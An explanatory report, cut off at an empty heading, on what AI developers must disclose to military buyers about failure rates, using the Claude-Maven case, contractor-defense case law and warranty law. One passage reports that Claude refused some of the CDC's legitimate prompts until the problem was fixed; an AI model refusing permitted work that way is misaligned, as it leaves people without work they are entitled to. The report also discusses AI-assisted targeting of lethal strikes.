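# What AI developers must tell military and other high-stakes buyers about failure rates and limits

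## How AI is sold for lethal and high-stakes use, and what disclosure means

Capability disclosure is what a seller tells a buyer about what a system can do, how often and under which conditions it fails, and what nobody has tested. Makers of aircraft, drugs and weapons have long had similar duties. Disclosure has become urgent for artificial intelligence (AI) because armed forces now buy general-purpose models, the kind that run consumer chatbots, and use them to plan air strikes. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model needs much the same information, but a military buyer needs it for decisions that it makes in secret, often in a hurry, and cannot reverse.

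### One sale, from developer to targeting cell

In November 2024 Anthropic arranged to offer its Claude models to US defense agencies through Palantir, a data-analytics contractor. Axios reported in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) that Claude would run on one of Palantir's most strictly vetted systems, hosted on Amazon's cloud. According to Scientific American, this made Claude, by public accounts, the first large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce language) to operate inside classified systems.

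Palantir also makes the Maven Smart System, which the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) uses to plan strikes. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), once Claude was added, commanders could generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, as an add-on interface that helped other modules work together while separate purpose-built models did the detecting. The disagreement matters for disclosure because a model that ranks targets fails in different ways from one that relays what a detector has found. A failure rate for one job is therefore poor evidence about the other.

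Maven has since stopped using Claude. The Pentagon barred Anthropic in early 2026 in a dispute over two use restrictions. A district court held the ban unlawful in August, but an appeals court upheld the ban in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon's Claude ban*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The sales arrangement is much the same, except that anyone may download an open-weight model, so its developer may have no contract with the military and no occasion to tell it anything beyond what is already public.

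### Who can observe what

Suppose an operator in a targeting cell wants to know how often the list on the screen is wrong. Six parties might be able to help: the developer, the integrator, the program office that bought the system, the testers, the commander and the operators themselves.

The developer has the fullest record of how its model behaves in the laboratory but almost no record of how it behaves in use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), treated as undisputed that Anthropic's only role in deployment on Pentagon systems was to supply the model. The company could not read military users' prompts. A monitoring tool gave those prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and it could not alter or shut down a model once it was in place. Anthropic did receive comments from customers,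 and by its account they were all positive, at least outside the dispute over use restrictions. Those comments are weak evidence of a low error rate, because customers do not complain about mistakes they have not noticed.

An integrator such as Palantir decides which data reach the model and how its output appears to the user, so it can test the assembled system. But it receives the model already built, and some faults arise only when two suppliers' products are combined. In a Navy exercise off California, drone boats from BlackSea Technologies running Anduril's autonomy software were so hard to coordinate that the Navy called a safety stand-down. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) attributes the trouble to the two contractors' software working poorly together, a problem Anduril said it later fixed.

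The program office can ask for information, but it may get little and be unable to check what it gets. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, gave vendors worksheets that asked, among other things, how they evaluated performance. Toh and Ayoub report that a review the next year found contractors tended to omit even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The review also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to assess the answers and depended on vendors to monitor themselves.

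Testers come closest to measuring the failure rate the operator wants to know. The Pentagon and the cloud providers ran their own evaluations of each new Claude model before it went into operational use. They gave it prompts that mimicked real tasks and compared its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performed nor supervised these evaluations. But testers learn only how a model handles the prompts they test, and a vendor that keeps ownership of key parts of a system can limit how deeply outsiders examine it.

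Commanders receive damage assessments after a strike but may struggle to trace a bad result to its source. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Defense One, preliminary findings suggested that the building had once been part of the military base next door, that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had missed the change. If so, the error was in a database, and testing the language model alone would not have found it. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry and AI's role remained unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

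Operators see every output but seldom learn which ones were wrong, and they have little time to find out. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, that cuts the working time per strike from about four hours to about 14 seconds. These figures come from the seller, and other officers may also review the targets. Sankar also said that users who build applications on the platform choose their own models. They can judge for themselves only whether a model is fast and pleasant to use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports such comparisons from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster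 than either.

So the information needed to work out an operator's error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong on a particular platform, with particular data, for a particular task, is scattered. Someone would have to combine the testers' trials, the integrator's logs and an assessment of each past strike. If a Pentagon office does this, outsiders are unlikely to hear of it. Toh and Ayoub complain that the department often withholds from Congress and the public even basic information about how well these systems work.

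### What a seller can disclose

A measured failure rate is a count of errors in a stated number of trials, on a stated task, under stated conditions. The rate can change a lot when the conditions do. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the target-recognition tools developed under Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent of the time in falling snow, while soldiers managed 84 percent. Those figures are old and the tools have probably improved, but a seller could have quoted the 60 percent truthfully and still misled a unit bound for a northern winter.

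Known limits are tasks or settings where the seller has reason to expect poor performance, whether or not anyone has measured it. A buyer can act on a disclosed limit even without a failure rate. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon by email that the company did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

A seller can describe the conditions in which it tested a system and leave the buyer to treat all others as unknown, since it cannot list every condition it has not tried. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate parts of Europe, which may then underperform in the tropics. Every figure in the weapon's test report could be accurate, and the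 buyer would still not know how it performs there.

Testing can turn an untested condition into a known limit with a measured success rate. In 2021, for example, the Air Force tried out a target-recognition system on footage shot from an untested angle that differed from its training footage, and the system correctly detected missile threats only 25 percent of the time.

AI developers already publish some of this information in system cards, documents that report a model's test results, known risks and limits. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* warns lawyers against assuming that a card describes a product in use, because developers often run the tests offline and may test the model without its surrounding safeguards. A card for Claude therefore does not describe Maven with Claude built in.

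### Disclosure, warranty, prohibition and technical block

A seller who tells a buyer that a detector performs badly in snow is making a disclosure. A seller who promises that the detector will work in snow is giving a warranty, and the buyer may have a legal claim if it does not. A warranty of fitness is a promise, stated or implied by law, that goods will suit the particular purpose for which the seller knows the buyer wants them. A contract term that forbids using the detector in snow is a use prohibition. Software that returns no detections when the ground is white is a technical block.

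In practice, disclosures, contractual limits and technical blocks overlap. Anthropic's usage policy barred applications "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", which both prohibited those uses and disclosed that Claude was unsuited to them. The Pentagon's version of the policy forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but only by contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. A technical block works without anyone's cooperation, but it can also stop legitimate work. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Buyers therefore have reason to ask about blocks as well as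 failure rates. According to a live account by Parloff (2026), James Harlow, the government's lawyer in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, argued at a July 2026 hearing that the Pentagon must be able to trust vendors to be forthright about the guardrails they install.

Many buyers would rather have no prohibitions. The Pentagon prefers an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a system for anything the law allows, without further limits from the seller. Such a clause does not address what the buyer knows about the system.

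### Weapons, advice and contract forms

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Decision-support software, such as Maven, proposes or ranks targets or courses of action for a person to decide on. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Software that only identifies targets seems to come under a separate 2024 national security memorandum, whose requirements an agency's own AI chief can waive.

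The distinction also affects how much a buyer can learn from a failure rate. If a system proposes wrong targets at a rate *e*, and the people reviewing its proposals catch a share *c* of the mistakes, wrong targets get through at the rate *e* × (1 − *c*). For example, if *e* is 5 percent (an invented figure, like the others here), reviewers who catch 80 percent of the mistakes let through one wrong target in every 100 proposals, and reviewers who catch 10 percent let through four or five. Nobody reviews individual targets in an autonomous weapon, so *c* is zero. A seller can at best disclose *e*, because *c* depends on the buyer's staffing, training and pace, and on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For a similar reason, Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply stricter oversight to any AI that contributes, with some degree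 of autonomy, to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it.

How much a seller must put in writing depends partly on the type of contract. A standard procurement contract follows the federal acquisition rules and includes the clauses they prescribe. Above a certain value, and where there is little competition, the seller must also certify that its cost and pricing data are "accurate, complete and current", but those data don't cover how often the product fails. An "other transaction" agreement is exempt from most of these rules. Congress created this type of agreement in 1989 to attract partners such as universities to prototype work, and it gives contractors more room to keep their intellectual property. The two sides negotiate much of the agreement, so it will probably require the seller to report failure rates only if someone asked for that.

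The Pentagon's spending on these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to a Government Accountability Office count that Toh and Ayoub cite. The agreements include awards totalling up to $800 million to four AI companies for military uses of their models. The Pentagon instead bought Maven licences as commercial items, a category that also exempts the seller from certifying its cost data.

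### Why a model is harder to describe than a missile

A missile has one main job and a fixed design, so its maker can fire a sample, count the hits and expect other missiles from the same production line to perform about as well. A language model summarises reports, translates intercepts, writes code and sorts target lists. Each task has its own failure rate, which changes with the language, the quality of the data and the wording of the request, so even twenty tasks in ten settings produce 200 failure rates.

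Those rates also go out of date. A deployed Claude model does not change, according to evidence that the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted, and the developer cannot patch it like ordinary software. The developer trains a new model to replace it entirely, so the buyer cannot assume that earlier test results still hold. Even an unchanged model can do worse over time if the enemy changes its equipment or camouflage. The platform's name stays the same when the model behind it changes. Michael told reporters that the industry's leader changes every month, "maybe every week", and gave this as a reason to keep several models on hand. Testers then have to keep several sets of results current.

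Buyers can learn less from inspecting an AI model than from inspecting hardware. Harlow told the court that a buyer can take a rifle apart and check it against the specification, whereas a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) is opaque and enormous. The judge, Rita Lin, wondered whether a drone with a hidden software component was so different. Harlow was concerned about concealed guardrails, but opacity also makes ordinary errors harder to find. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that AI systems are brittle, meaning that their performance can fall quickly when conditions differ from those in training, sometimes because of changes that a person would think irrelevant.

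The model is at least cheaper to test than a missile. Each test launch uses up a missile, while a thousand more prompts cost little apart from the labour of writing them and judging the answers.

### Two questions

Statutes, contract clauses, and court decisions partly determine what a developer must tell the buyer. The court decisions concern the government contractor defense, which shields a military supplier from injury suits under state law only if, among other conditions, it has warned the government of dangers it knew about. Case histories show what sellers have withheld and what happened as a result. Government tests and audits, and research on measuring AI systems, help show what a seller could find out if it tried.

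The other question is whether honest disclosure protects soldiers and civilians better than use prohibitions do. A prohibition covers only the uses it names and depends on the buyer complying, while disclosure depends on the buyer reading it, believing it and acting on it. Economic theory predicts how sellers and buyers behave under each arrangement, experiments test whether people decide better when they know a machine's error rate, and the record of past prohibitions shows what happened when governments wanted them removed.

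## Court decisions on when a military supplier must warn the government

US courts' main rule on what a military supplier must tell the government is the warning condition of the government contractor defense. A supplier that knew of a danger and did not tell the government loses the defense, but it is liable only if someone who is able to sue wins under state law. The leading cases concern a helicopter hatch, a pilot's harness, a herbicide and a suicide bombing, so applying them to AI means arguing by analogy.

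### The escape hatch

The defense comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). On 27 April 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. Boyle's father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that had built the helicopter. The escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut once the helicopter was submerged, and other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded Boyle's father $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

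The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that federal law can displace state law in such a case, even though Congress had passed no statute to that effect. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion drew on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence but not for the way they exercise a "discretionary function". Scalia wrote that choosing a design for military equipment is such a function because it involves trading safety against combat effectiveness. If juries could make contractors pay for designs that the government had chosen, contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk, and the government would end up paying for a decision that nobody could sue it over directly.

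A contractor escapes liability for a design defect if the government approved "reasonably precise specifications", the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that the contractor knew of and the government did not. The first two conditions ensure that an official, and not just the contractor, considered the disputed feature. Without the warning condition, the defense would give contractors some incentive to keep quiet about a danger, because disclosing it could lose them the contract and hiding it would not make them liable.

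The Court considered a stricter test from the Eleventh Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts. The test would have required a contractor with more than a minimal part in the design to warn the government of the risks and tell it about any alternative designs the contractor could reasonably be said to know. Scalia allowed that this might be "a perfectly reasonable tort rule" but rejected it. He thought it would discourage contractors from helping with design, because they would be at risk unless they identified every defect.

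Justice William Brennan, in dissent, objected that approval might be only a rubber stamp from an official who had never noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. A contractor that had also missed the defect could then use the defense, however blatant the defect was. Brennan also doubted that liability would cost the government money overall, because the threat of being sued leads manufacturers to prevent injuries that the government would otherwise have to pay for.

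The majority sent the case back without deciding whether Sikorsky had met the conditions. The appeals court was to decide whether any reasonable jury could have found that Sikorsky had not.

### Equipment bought from stock

In an example that matters for AI, Scalia described a procurement officer who orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outward. He reasoned that the government has no significant interest in that feature, so state law still applies. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) repeated that state law generally still applies when the equipment was a stock model or when the government's specifications did not address the alleged defect.

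Appeals courts have had to decide which military products count as off-the-shelf. In *In Re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation* (2008), which concerned the herbicide that US forces used in Vietnam, the Second Circuit accepted that a company selling a product "as-is" cannot use the government contractor defense, but held that Agent Orange was not such a product. One of its two ingredients, 2,4,5-T, was sold commercially in concentrations of up to 55 percent, while the military ordered it at more than 90 percent purity. In *Miller v. Diamond Shamrock Co* (2001), a separate suit by civilians who had worked on aircraft that sprayed the herbicide, the Fifth Circuit left open whether the supplier of an off-the-shelf item can ever use the defense. It rejected the argument that a mixture of commercial ingredients must itself be a commercial product, because everything can eventually be broken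 down into off-the-shelf parts.

A component can also stop counting as a stock product when it is tested and integrated into a larger system. The Fifth Circuit's *Kerstetter v. Pacific Scientific Company* (2000) arose from the death of David Huber, a Navy instructor who went through the aircraft's canopy when his harness came undone during a training manoeuvre in 1995. The plaintiff said that the aircraft's maker had bought the harness off the shelf. The court replied that Navy engineers had approved the harness as part of a complex aircraft and tested it there, rather than ordering it as they would light bulbs.

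A frontier model that a developer sells in the same form to banks and the Pentagon looks much like the stock helicopter. If the Pentagon has specified a special version, tested it and sent it back for changes, the developer can argue that the model is more like the harness. Many military systems put a stock model inside a customised platform, so the integrator might have a defense for the platform while the developer has none for the model.

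A developer may also gain protection after the first sale if the government learns of a defect and reorders the product anyway. The Second Circuit relied on one of its earlier cases, about a parachute cable whose protective coating was prone to cuts, which let the steel corrode. The Air Force investigated, decided that changing its maintenance manual would deal with the problem, and ordered more of the same cable. By reordering with knowledge of the defect, it had in effect approved the design. The court applied the same reasoning to Agent Orange. The contracts did not mention dioxin, the toxic contaminant in 2,4,5-T, but in April 1963 the Army reviewed the toxicity of a similar herbicide, concluded that it was no health hazard as used, and went on buying.

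On that reasoning, an AI developer that tells the Pentagon about a specific weakness before a renewal might gain a defense it lacked at the start. A general notice that the model makes mistakes would probably not be enough, because in both cases officials had examined the particular defect. It is also unclear how far the Second Circuit's approach survives *Hencely*, in which the Supreme Court treated silence in the specifications as a reason to let a suit proceed.

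### Which dangers a supplier must disclose

The warning condition requires a supplier to disclose only the dangers it actually knew about. In Huber's aircraft, the control stick could catch the harness buckle and open it. The aircraft's maker first heard of harnesses releasing on their own at a meeting with the Navy in 1985, ten years before the accident. The Fifth Circuit held that the contractors had no duty to warn the Navy of something it already knew. The court added that a contractor need not warn of defects it "only should have known" about, and that the condition is not meant to encourage contractors to look for hidden defects.

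The plaintiffs in *Miller* argued that constructive knowledge, meaning what a company ought to have known, should also defeat the defense. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that if contractors were liable for hidden defects, they would hesitate to supply equipment that nobody had fully tested, even when the military had decided that it could not wait. This is a serious argument in wartime, but it is less persuasive for a product that the military buys in peacetime and keeps for years.

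The same court thought it enough that knowledge of Agent Orange's hazards was widespread within the government, even if only at its lower levels. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who had commanded US naval forces in Vietnam, had stated in an affidavit that no manufacturer warned him about Agent Orange and that he did not know of its hazards. An AI supplier might therefore meet the condition by telling a Pentagon test office about a fault, even if the commander who relied on the system never heard about it.

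A supplier also does not have to tell the government everything it knows. The chemical companies knew that dioxin could give their production workers chloracne, a severe skin disease, and could damage their livers. The Second Circuit doubted that they could prove, without a trial, that they had shared all their knowledge. They won anyway, because nothing in the record suggested that they had withheld a danger that would have changed the military's decision. The test is whether a hazard was "substantial enough to influence the military decision". The court thought that a complete list of hazards would overwhelm officials and obscure the ones that mattered.

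Requiring warnings only about important hazards is sensible for AI, since a developer may know of thousands of prompts that make its model fail. But a supplier can identify those hazards only if it knows how the buyer intends to use the product. The chemical companies knew that their product was a defoliant, and some of them attended the Army's 1963 meeting on toxicity. Anthropic, by contrast, could not read military users' prompts. A developer in that position might know that its model confuses two similar place names but not that anyone was using it to match addresses to strike coordinates.

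### Warnings meant for the operator

Telling the government about a danger is different from telling the soldier who will face it. In *Tate v. Boeing Helicopters* (1995), the Sixth Circuit considered the crash of a Chinook helicopter at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in July 1990. The crew was practising with a concrete block of nearly eight tons slung from two hooks. The block lodged in a hillside, one sling stayed on its hook when the copilot tried to release the load, and the helicopter pitched into the ground, killing three of the five people aboard.

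One survivor and relatives of the dead sued and lost their claim that the hooks were badly designed. The Army had reviewed a document stating that the hooks must face forward and swivel through 40 degrees, and both Boeing and the Army's own manual had warned that a load might fail to release. The Sixth Circuit held that the plaintiffs' other claim, that the crew had not been adequately warned, needed separate treatment because an official who approves a design has not necessarily considered what to tell its users.

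The court therefore adapted the three conditions. The government must have exercised its discretion and approved the warnings, if any. The contractor must have supplied the warnings the government approved. The contractor must also have told the government about any dangers the contractor knew of and the government did not. Approval has to involve real scrutiny, but the government need not have written the warnings itself or forbidden stronger ones. When the case came back, the trial court ruled for the defense again, and the Sixth Circuit upheld that ruling in *Tate v. Boeing Helicopters* (1998).

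The Fifth Circuit applied a similar test in the harness case and found it met because the Navy had approved and edited the warnings in the flight manual. This was enough even though the manual contained no express evaluation of a warning about accidental release. The court added that contractors need not warn the victim directly.

For an AI system, the equivalent of a flight manual includes the training course, the user guide and whatever the screen shows next to each result. Suppose a developer tells the program office that its model is unreliable at night, but the integrator's display marks every detection with the same green box, as if all were equally reliable. The operator, who needs the warning, has not received it. If Pentagon officials considered and approved that display, the defense may cover a claim that it misled the operator. If nobody in government looked at it, the claim can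 probably proceed.

### Why it can pay not to test

The warning condition covers only what a supplier knows, so a supplier can satisfy it by knowing little. For example, a developer may be deciding whether to test its model on infrared images before a sale. If the test reveals a serious fault, the developer must either tell the Pentagon and risk the contract or say nothing and give up the defense. It can avoid that choice by skipping the test, which lets it keep the contract and leaves it with nothing to disclose.

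An invented example shows how large the difference might be. Suppose the contract would bring in $100 million of profit, the test has a 30 percent chance of revealing a serious fault, and the Pentagon would cancel in half of those cases. An honest developer that runs the test loses an average of $15 million in profit (30 percent of 50 percent of $100 million), plus the cost of the test. A good result would make up for this only if the Pentagon paid more for a tested model or were more likely to buy one.

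The judges considered this. The U.S. Supreme Court wanted suppliers to keep telling officials what they already knew, and thought that a supplier required to find every defect would stay out of the design process. The government can also test equipment itself or make testing part of the contract. These arguments are stronger for a helicopter than for a language model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

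AI developers test their models a great deal, both for commercial reasons and because they publish system cards, so they know about the faults those tests reveal. That limits the problem for general faults. But a developer has no commercial reason to test how well its model tells a school from a barracks in satellite images, so it can most easily skip tests of this kind.

The harness and herbicide cases also do not settle what it means for a company to know something. A company with thousands of logged test runs might have a failure recorded in a results file that no employee has opened. If courts counted only what people had read, developers would have a reason to avoid reading results as well as running tests.

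### Contractors in a war zone

For years, several appeals courts gave military contractors a broader protection that did not depend on warning the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act preserves the government's immunity from claims arising from combatant activities in wartime, and these courts extended that principle to contractors working under military command. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the extension by six votes to three in *Hencely* on 22 April 2026.

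On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative hired by a Fluor subcontractor, set off a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The attack killed five people and wounded 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist who had confronted Nayeb, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries and is permanently disabled. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible. The company had let Nayeb borrow tools that his job did not require and that were used to make the bomb, and it had failed to escort him off the base as its contract required. Hencely sued under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit threw out the case, reasoning that such wartime suits conflict with federal policy even if the contractor disobeyed its instructions.

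Justice Clarence Thomas, for the majority, wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor when the government has directed it to do what the suit complains of. Nobody had directed Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas compared the contract to one of Scalia's examples, in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not its design. The manufacturer can meet those terms and also add a safety feature that state law requires, so the contract and state law do not conflict. In combat, state law ceases to apply, if at all, only when the contested action can reasonably be considered the military's own.

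Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued that the Constitution bars the suit because it gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone. Alito expected Fluor to defend itself by blaming the military for hiring former Taliban members. A trial might then expose sensitive documents, require officers to testify and lead a jury to judge military strategy. These concerns would apply at least as strongly to a suit over an AI targeting system, where the main evidence would be classified test reports and strike records.

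The decision overrode the Fourth Circuit's rule and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026), the tests that other appeals courts, including the D.C. and Third Circuits, had used for claims arising from combat. The law firm Miller & Chevalier wrote in *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability in Hencely* (2026) that the decision weakens defenses military contractors had long relied on.

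Weapons makers probably keep more protection than companies that run bases. If the relatives of someone killed in an air strike sue the weapon's maker because the military chose the wrong target, they are challenging a military decision, and Thomas's reasoning leaves room for a court to dismiss the case. The outcome is less clear if they claim that the developer of the targeting software concealed a fault in it, because the military would have decided to fire without knowing the error rate it was accepting. A developer that had disclosed the rate could more fairly argue that the military chose to take the risk.

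### Who could sue

The warning condition affects a supplier's behaviour only if someone could sue. Soldiers are the most likely plaintiffs. The Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* generally bars them from suing the government for injuries suffered in the course of military service, but they and their families can sue the supplier, as Boyle's father and Hencely did. The supplier then has to show that a defense applies.

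American civilians can sue suppliers under state law too, and the defense applies equally to their suits. Scalia declined to base it on *Feres* partly because that decision covers only service members. He wrote that a person living near an airfield, like a soldier, should not be able to use state law to challenge the noise of jet engines the government orders.

Foreign civilians are in a much weaker position, though they are the most exposed to a targeting error abroad. Until recently, some relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law. Three Iraqis used it to sue CACI Premier Technology, a US contractor, over their torture at Abu Ghraib prison in 2003. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026), detainees sued in 2008 on 20 grounds,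 only two of which remained after 16 years and five appeals. In 2024 a jury awarded each of the three $14 million, and the appeals court upheld the award in March 2026.

The award lasted five more months. In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under the statute. On 28 August the Fourth Circuit withdrew its March decision in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026) and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court had left in place only the assumption that people can sue over three wrongs familiar in the eighteenth century: piracy, violation of safe conducts and infringement of the rights of ambassadors. The Iraqis argued that CACI's conduct was akin to piracy, but the Fourth Circuit was not persuaded. A claim under the statute by a family whose home an AI system had mistaken for a command post would also fail.

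Such a family could still try an ordinary injury claim under state or foreign law. The plaintiffs in *Cisco* now argue that the trial court can hear their state-law claims, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). Alito pointed out in *Hencely* that some states, including South Carolina, apply the law of the place where the injury happened, which in that case could mean Afghan law as it stood in 2016. The majority was less concerned, noting that American courts have long handled foreign law. The practical obstacle may be greater than the legal ones, because the family would have to find out that an AI system had been involved and whose system it was. Eight months after the missile strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

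### An AI targeting aid under the three conditions

Suppose a developer licenses a model to an integrator, which builds it into a tool that labels vehicles in drone video. The Pentagon's contract requires correct labels 90 percent of the time. In the developer's own tests, the model is right only 70 percent of the time when camouflage nets cover part of a vehicle, but the developer tells nobody. A crew trusts a wrong label and fires on an American truck, killing soldiers, and their families sue the developer.

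The developer would struggle to show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications. A 90 percent target, like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, fixes a result and leaves the method to the maker. Vaguer terms such as "robust" or "trustworthy" would help the developer even less, since the Fifth Circuit counts detailed, quantitative specifications as precise, but not general demands that a product be failsafe or simple. That court also asks whether officials reviewed the design in a "continuous back and forth" with the contractor, and the Pentagon's trials of new models would count in the developer's favour. But no document states that a model will mistake a netted truck for a tank, so officials could not find that flaw on paper the way the Army's engineers could find that the Chinook's hooks faced forward.

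The developer would have a stronger case if the dispute were about a choice officials had made. A targeting aid usually has a threshold, the level of confidence at which it labels a vehicle as hostile. A lower threshold catches more enemy tanks but also mislabels more friendly trucks. An official who sets the threshold after seeing both error rates is trading safety against combat effectiveness, the kind of decision the defense is meant to protect. The official can do this only if someone has measured and disclosed the rates.

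Conformity to the specifications is easier to prove, perhaps too easy. If the contract allows ten wrong labels in every hundred, one fatal error does not show that the system failed to meet it. The Fifth Circuit has held that a product conforms even if its design fails to achieve its purpose, unless the fault comes from a departure from the specifications. In *Miller* it also accepted the government's signed inspection forms, together with the product's extensive use, as proof of conformity. A model whose accuracy falls because the enemy has bought new camouflage nets would still conform, because the model has not changed. The clearest breach would be an error in delivery, such as a corrupted file or the wrong version of the model. That would resemble a manufacturing defect, against which the defense gives suppliers less protection. In a suit over the crash of an F-4 fighter, the Fifth Circuit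 (1993) reversed a judgment for the manufacturer only on the manufacturing-defect part of the claim.

The developer fails the warning condition. It knew the 70 percent figure, which would surely have influenced a decision to use the aid against an enemy that hides its vehicles. Telling only the integrator might not have been enough, because the condition requires warning the United States. A line in a long public system card might not have been enough either, given the Second Circuit's concern that lists of minor risks can bury the important ones. If the Pentagon's testers had already found the problem, the developer would not have needed to report it. If the developer had never tried its model on netted vehicles, it would have met the condition without saying anything.

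This developer would probably fail the defense's specifications requirement anyway. Ordinary negligence law would then apply, and a jury can generally consider what a careful company would have discovered. So a company that sells an off-the-shelf model may have more legal reason to test it than one whose model the Pentagon has specified in detail and approved. An open-weight developer with no government contract has an even weaker claim to the defense, because it has no contractual duty that state law could conflict with.

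### Protection by statute

Congress could replace these rules with its own. Contractors pressed it for protection in the 1980s, and Brennan's dissent in *Boyle* lists several bills that Congress considered but did not pass. But Congress has given some groups of contractors express protection from suits, including those in the atomic weapons testing programme, as Thomas noted in *Hencely*.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could leave the matter to the courts after *Hencely*. It could instead bar all suits over combatant activities, including those against contractors that broke their contracts, or protect only contractors that were following specific government commands. It could also exclude contractors from the combatant-activities exception.

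None of these options makes protection depend on what the contractor disclosed. A statute might do so by following the Eleventh Circuit's rejected test, which would have protected a contractor that warned the government of a design's risks, described the alternatives and received clear authority to go ahead. For AI, Congress could also require developers to say which intended uses they had not tested, so that they would gain nothing by skipping a test and keeping quiet about it.

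## Warranties of fitness in weapons and AI contracts

The government contractor defense matters only after someone is injured and sues. A warranty can give the buyer a claim as soon as a product fails to do what the seller promised, and the buyer need not prove that the seller was careless or knew of the fault. A military buyer could in principle use a warranty to hold an AI developer responsible for a model that proposes the wrong targets. But the promise of fitness depends on the purpose stated in the contract, and a contract for a general-purpose model may include very little detail about its purpose.

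### How a seller comes to give a warranty

American sales law comes mainly from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. Every state except Louisiana has adopted its article on goods. Under section 2-313, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods, making a promise about them, describing them or showing a sample, as long as this becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. A developer that tells a buyer its detector found 94 percent of the tanks in a set of desert footage has probably given an express warranty. Praise and opinion, such as calling the detector world-class, do not create one.

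Other warranties arise without anyone stating them. Under section 2-314, a merchant who deals in goods of a certain kind implicitly promises that they are merchantable, which means roughly that they would pass without objection in the trade and are fit for their ordinary purposes. Section 2-315 adds a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose if the seller has reason to know, when the contract is made, the buyer's purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to provide suitable goods. The code's official commentary gives the example of shoes, which are ordinarily used for walking on level ground, though a seller may know that a customer wants a pair for climbing mountains. A language model that summarises documents well may be merchantable but unfit for ranking targets.

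Sellers can disclaim both implied warranties under section 2-316. A written disclaimer has to be conspicuous, which is why so many contracts have a paragraph in capital letters, and a disclaimer of merchantability has to use the word "merchantability". Selling goods "as is" usually disclaims both warranties. A buyer who examined the goods before the sale, or refused to, also has no implied warranty against defects that the examination should have revealed. A military buyer that tested a model thoroughly could therefore have no implied warranty against a fault its testers missed but should have found.

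An express warranty is harder to disclaim. If a contract both states the 94 percent figure and disclaims all warranties, and the two cannot reasonably be reconciled, the disclaimer fails. A figure the seller gave only in a sales meeting gives the buyer less protection, because courts often refuse to add spoken promises to a contract that the parties wrote as their complete agreement.

### Whether a model counts as goods

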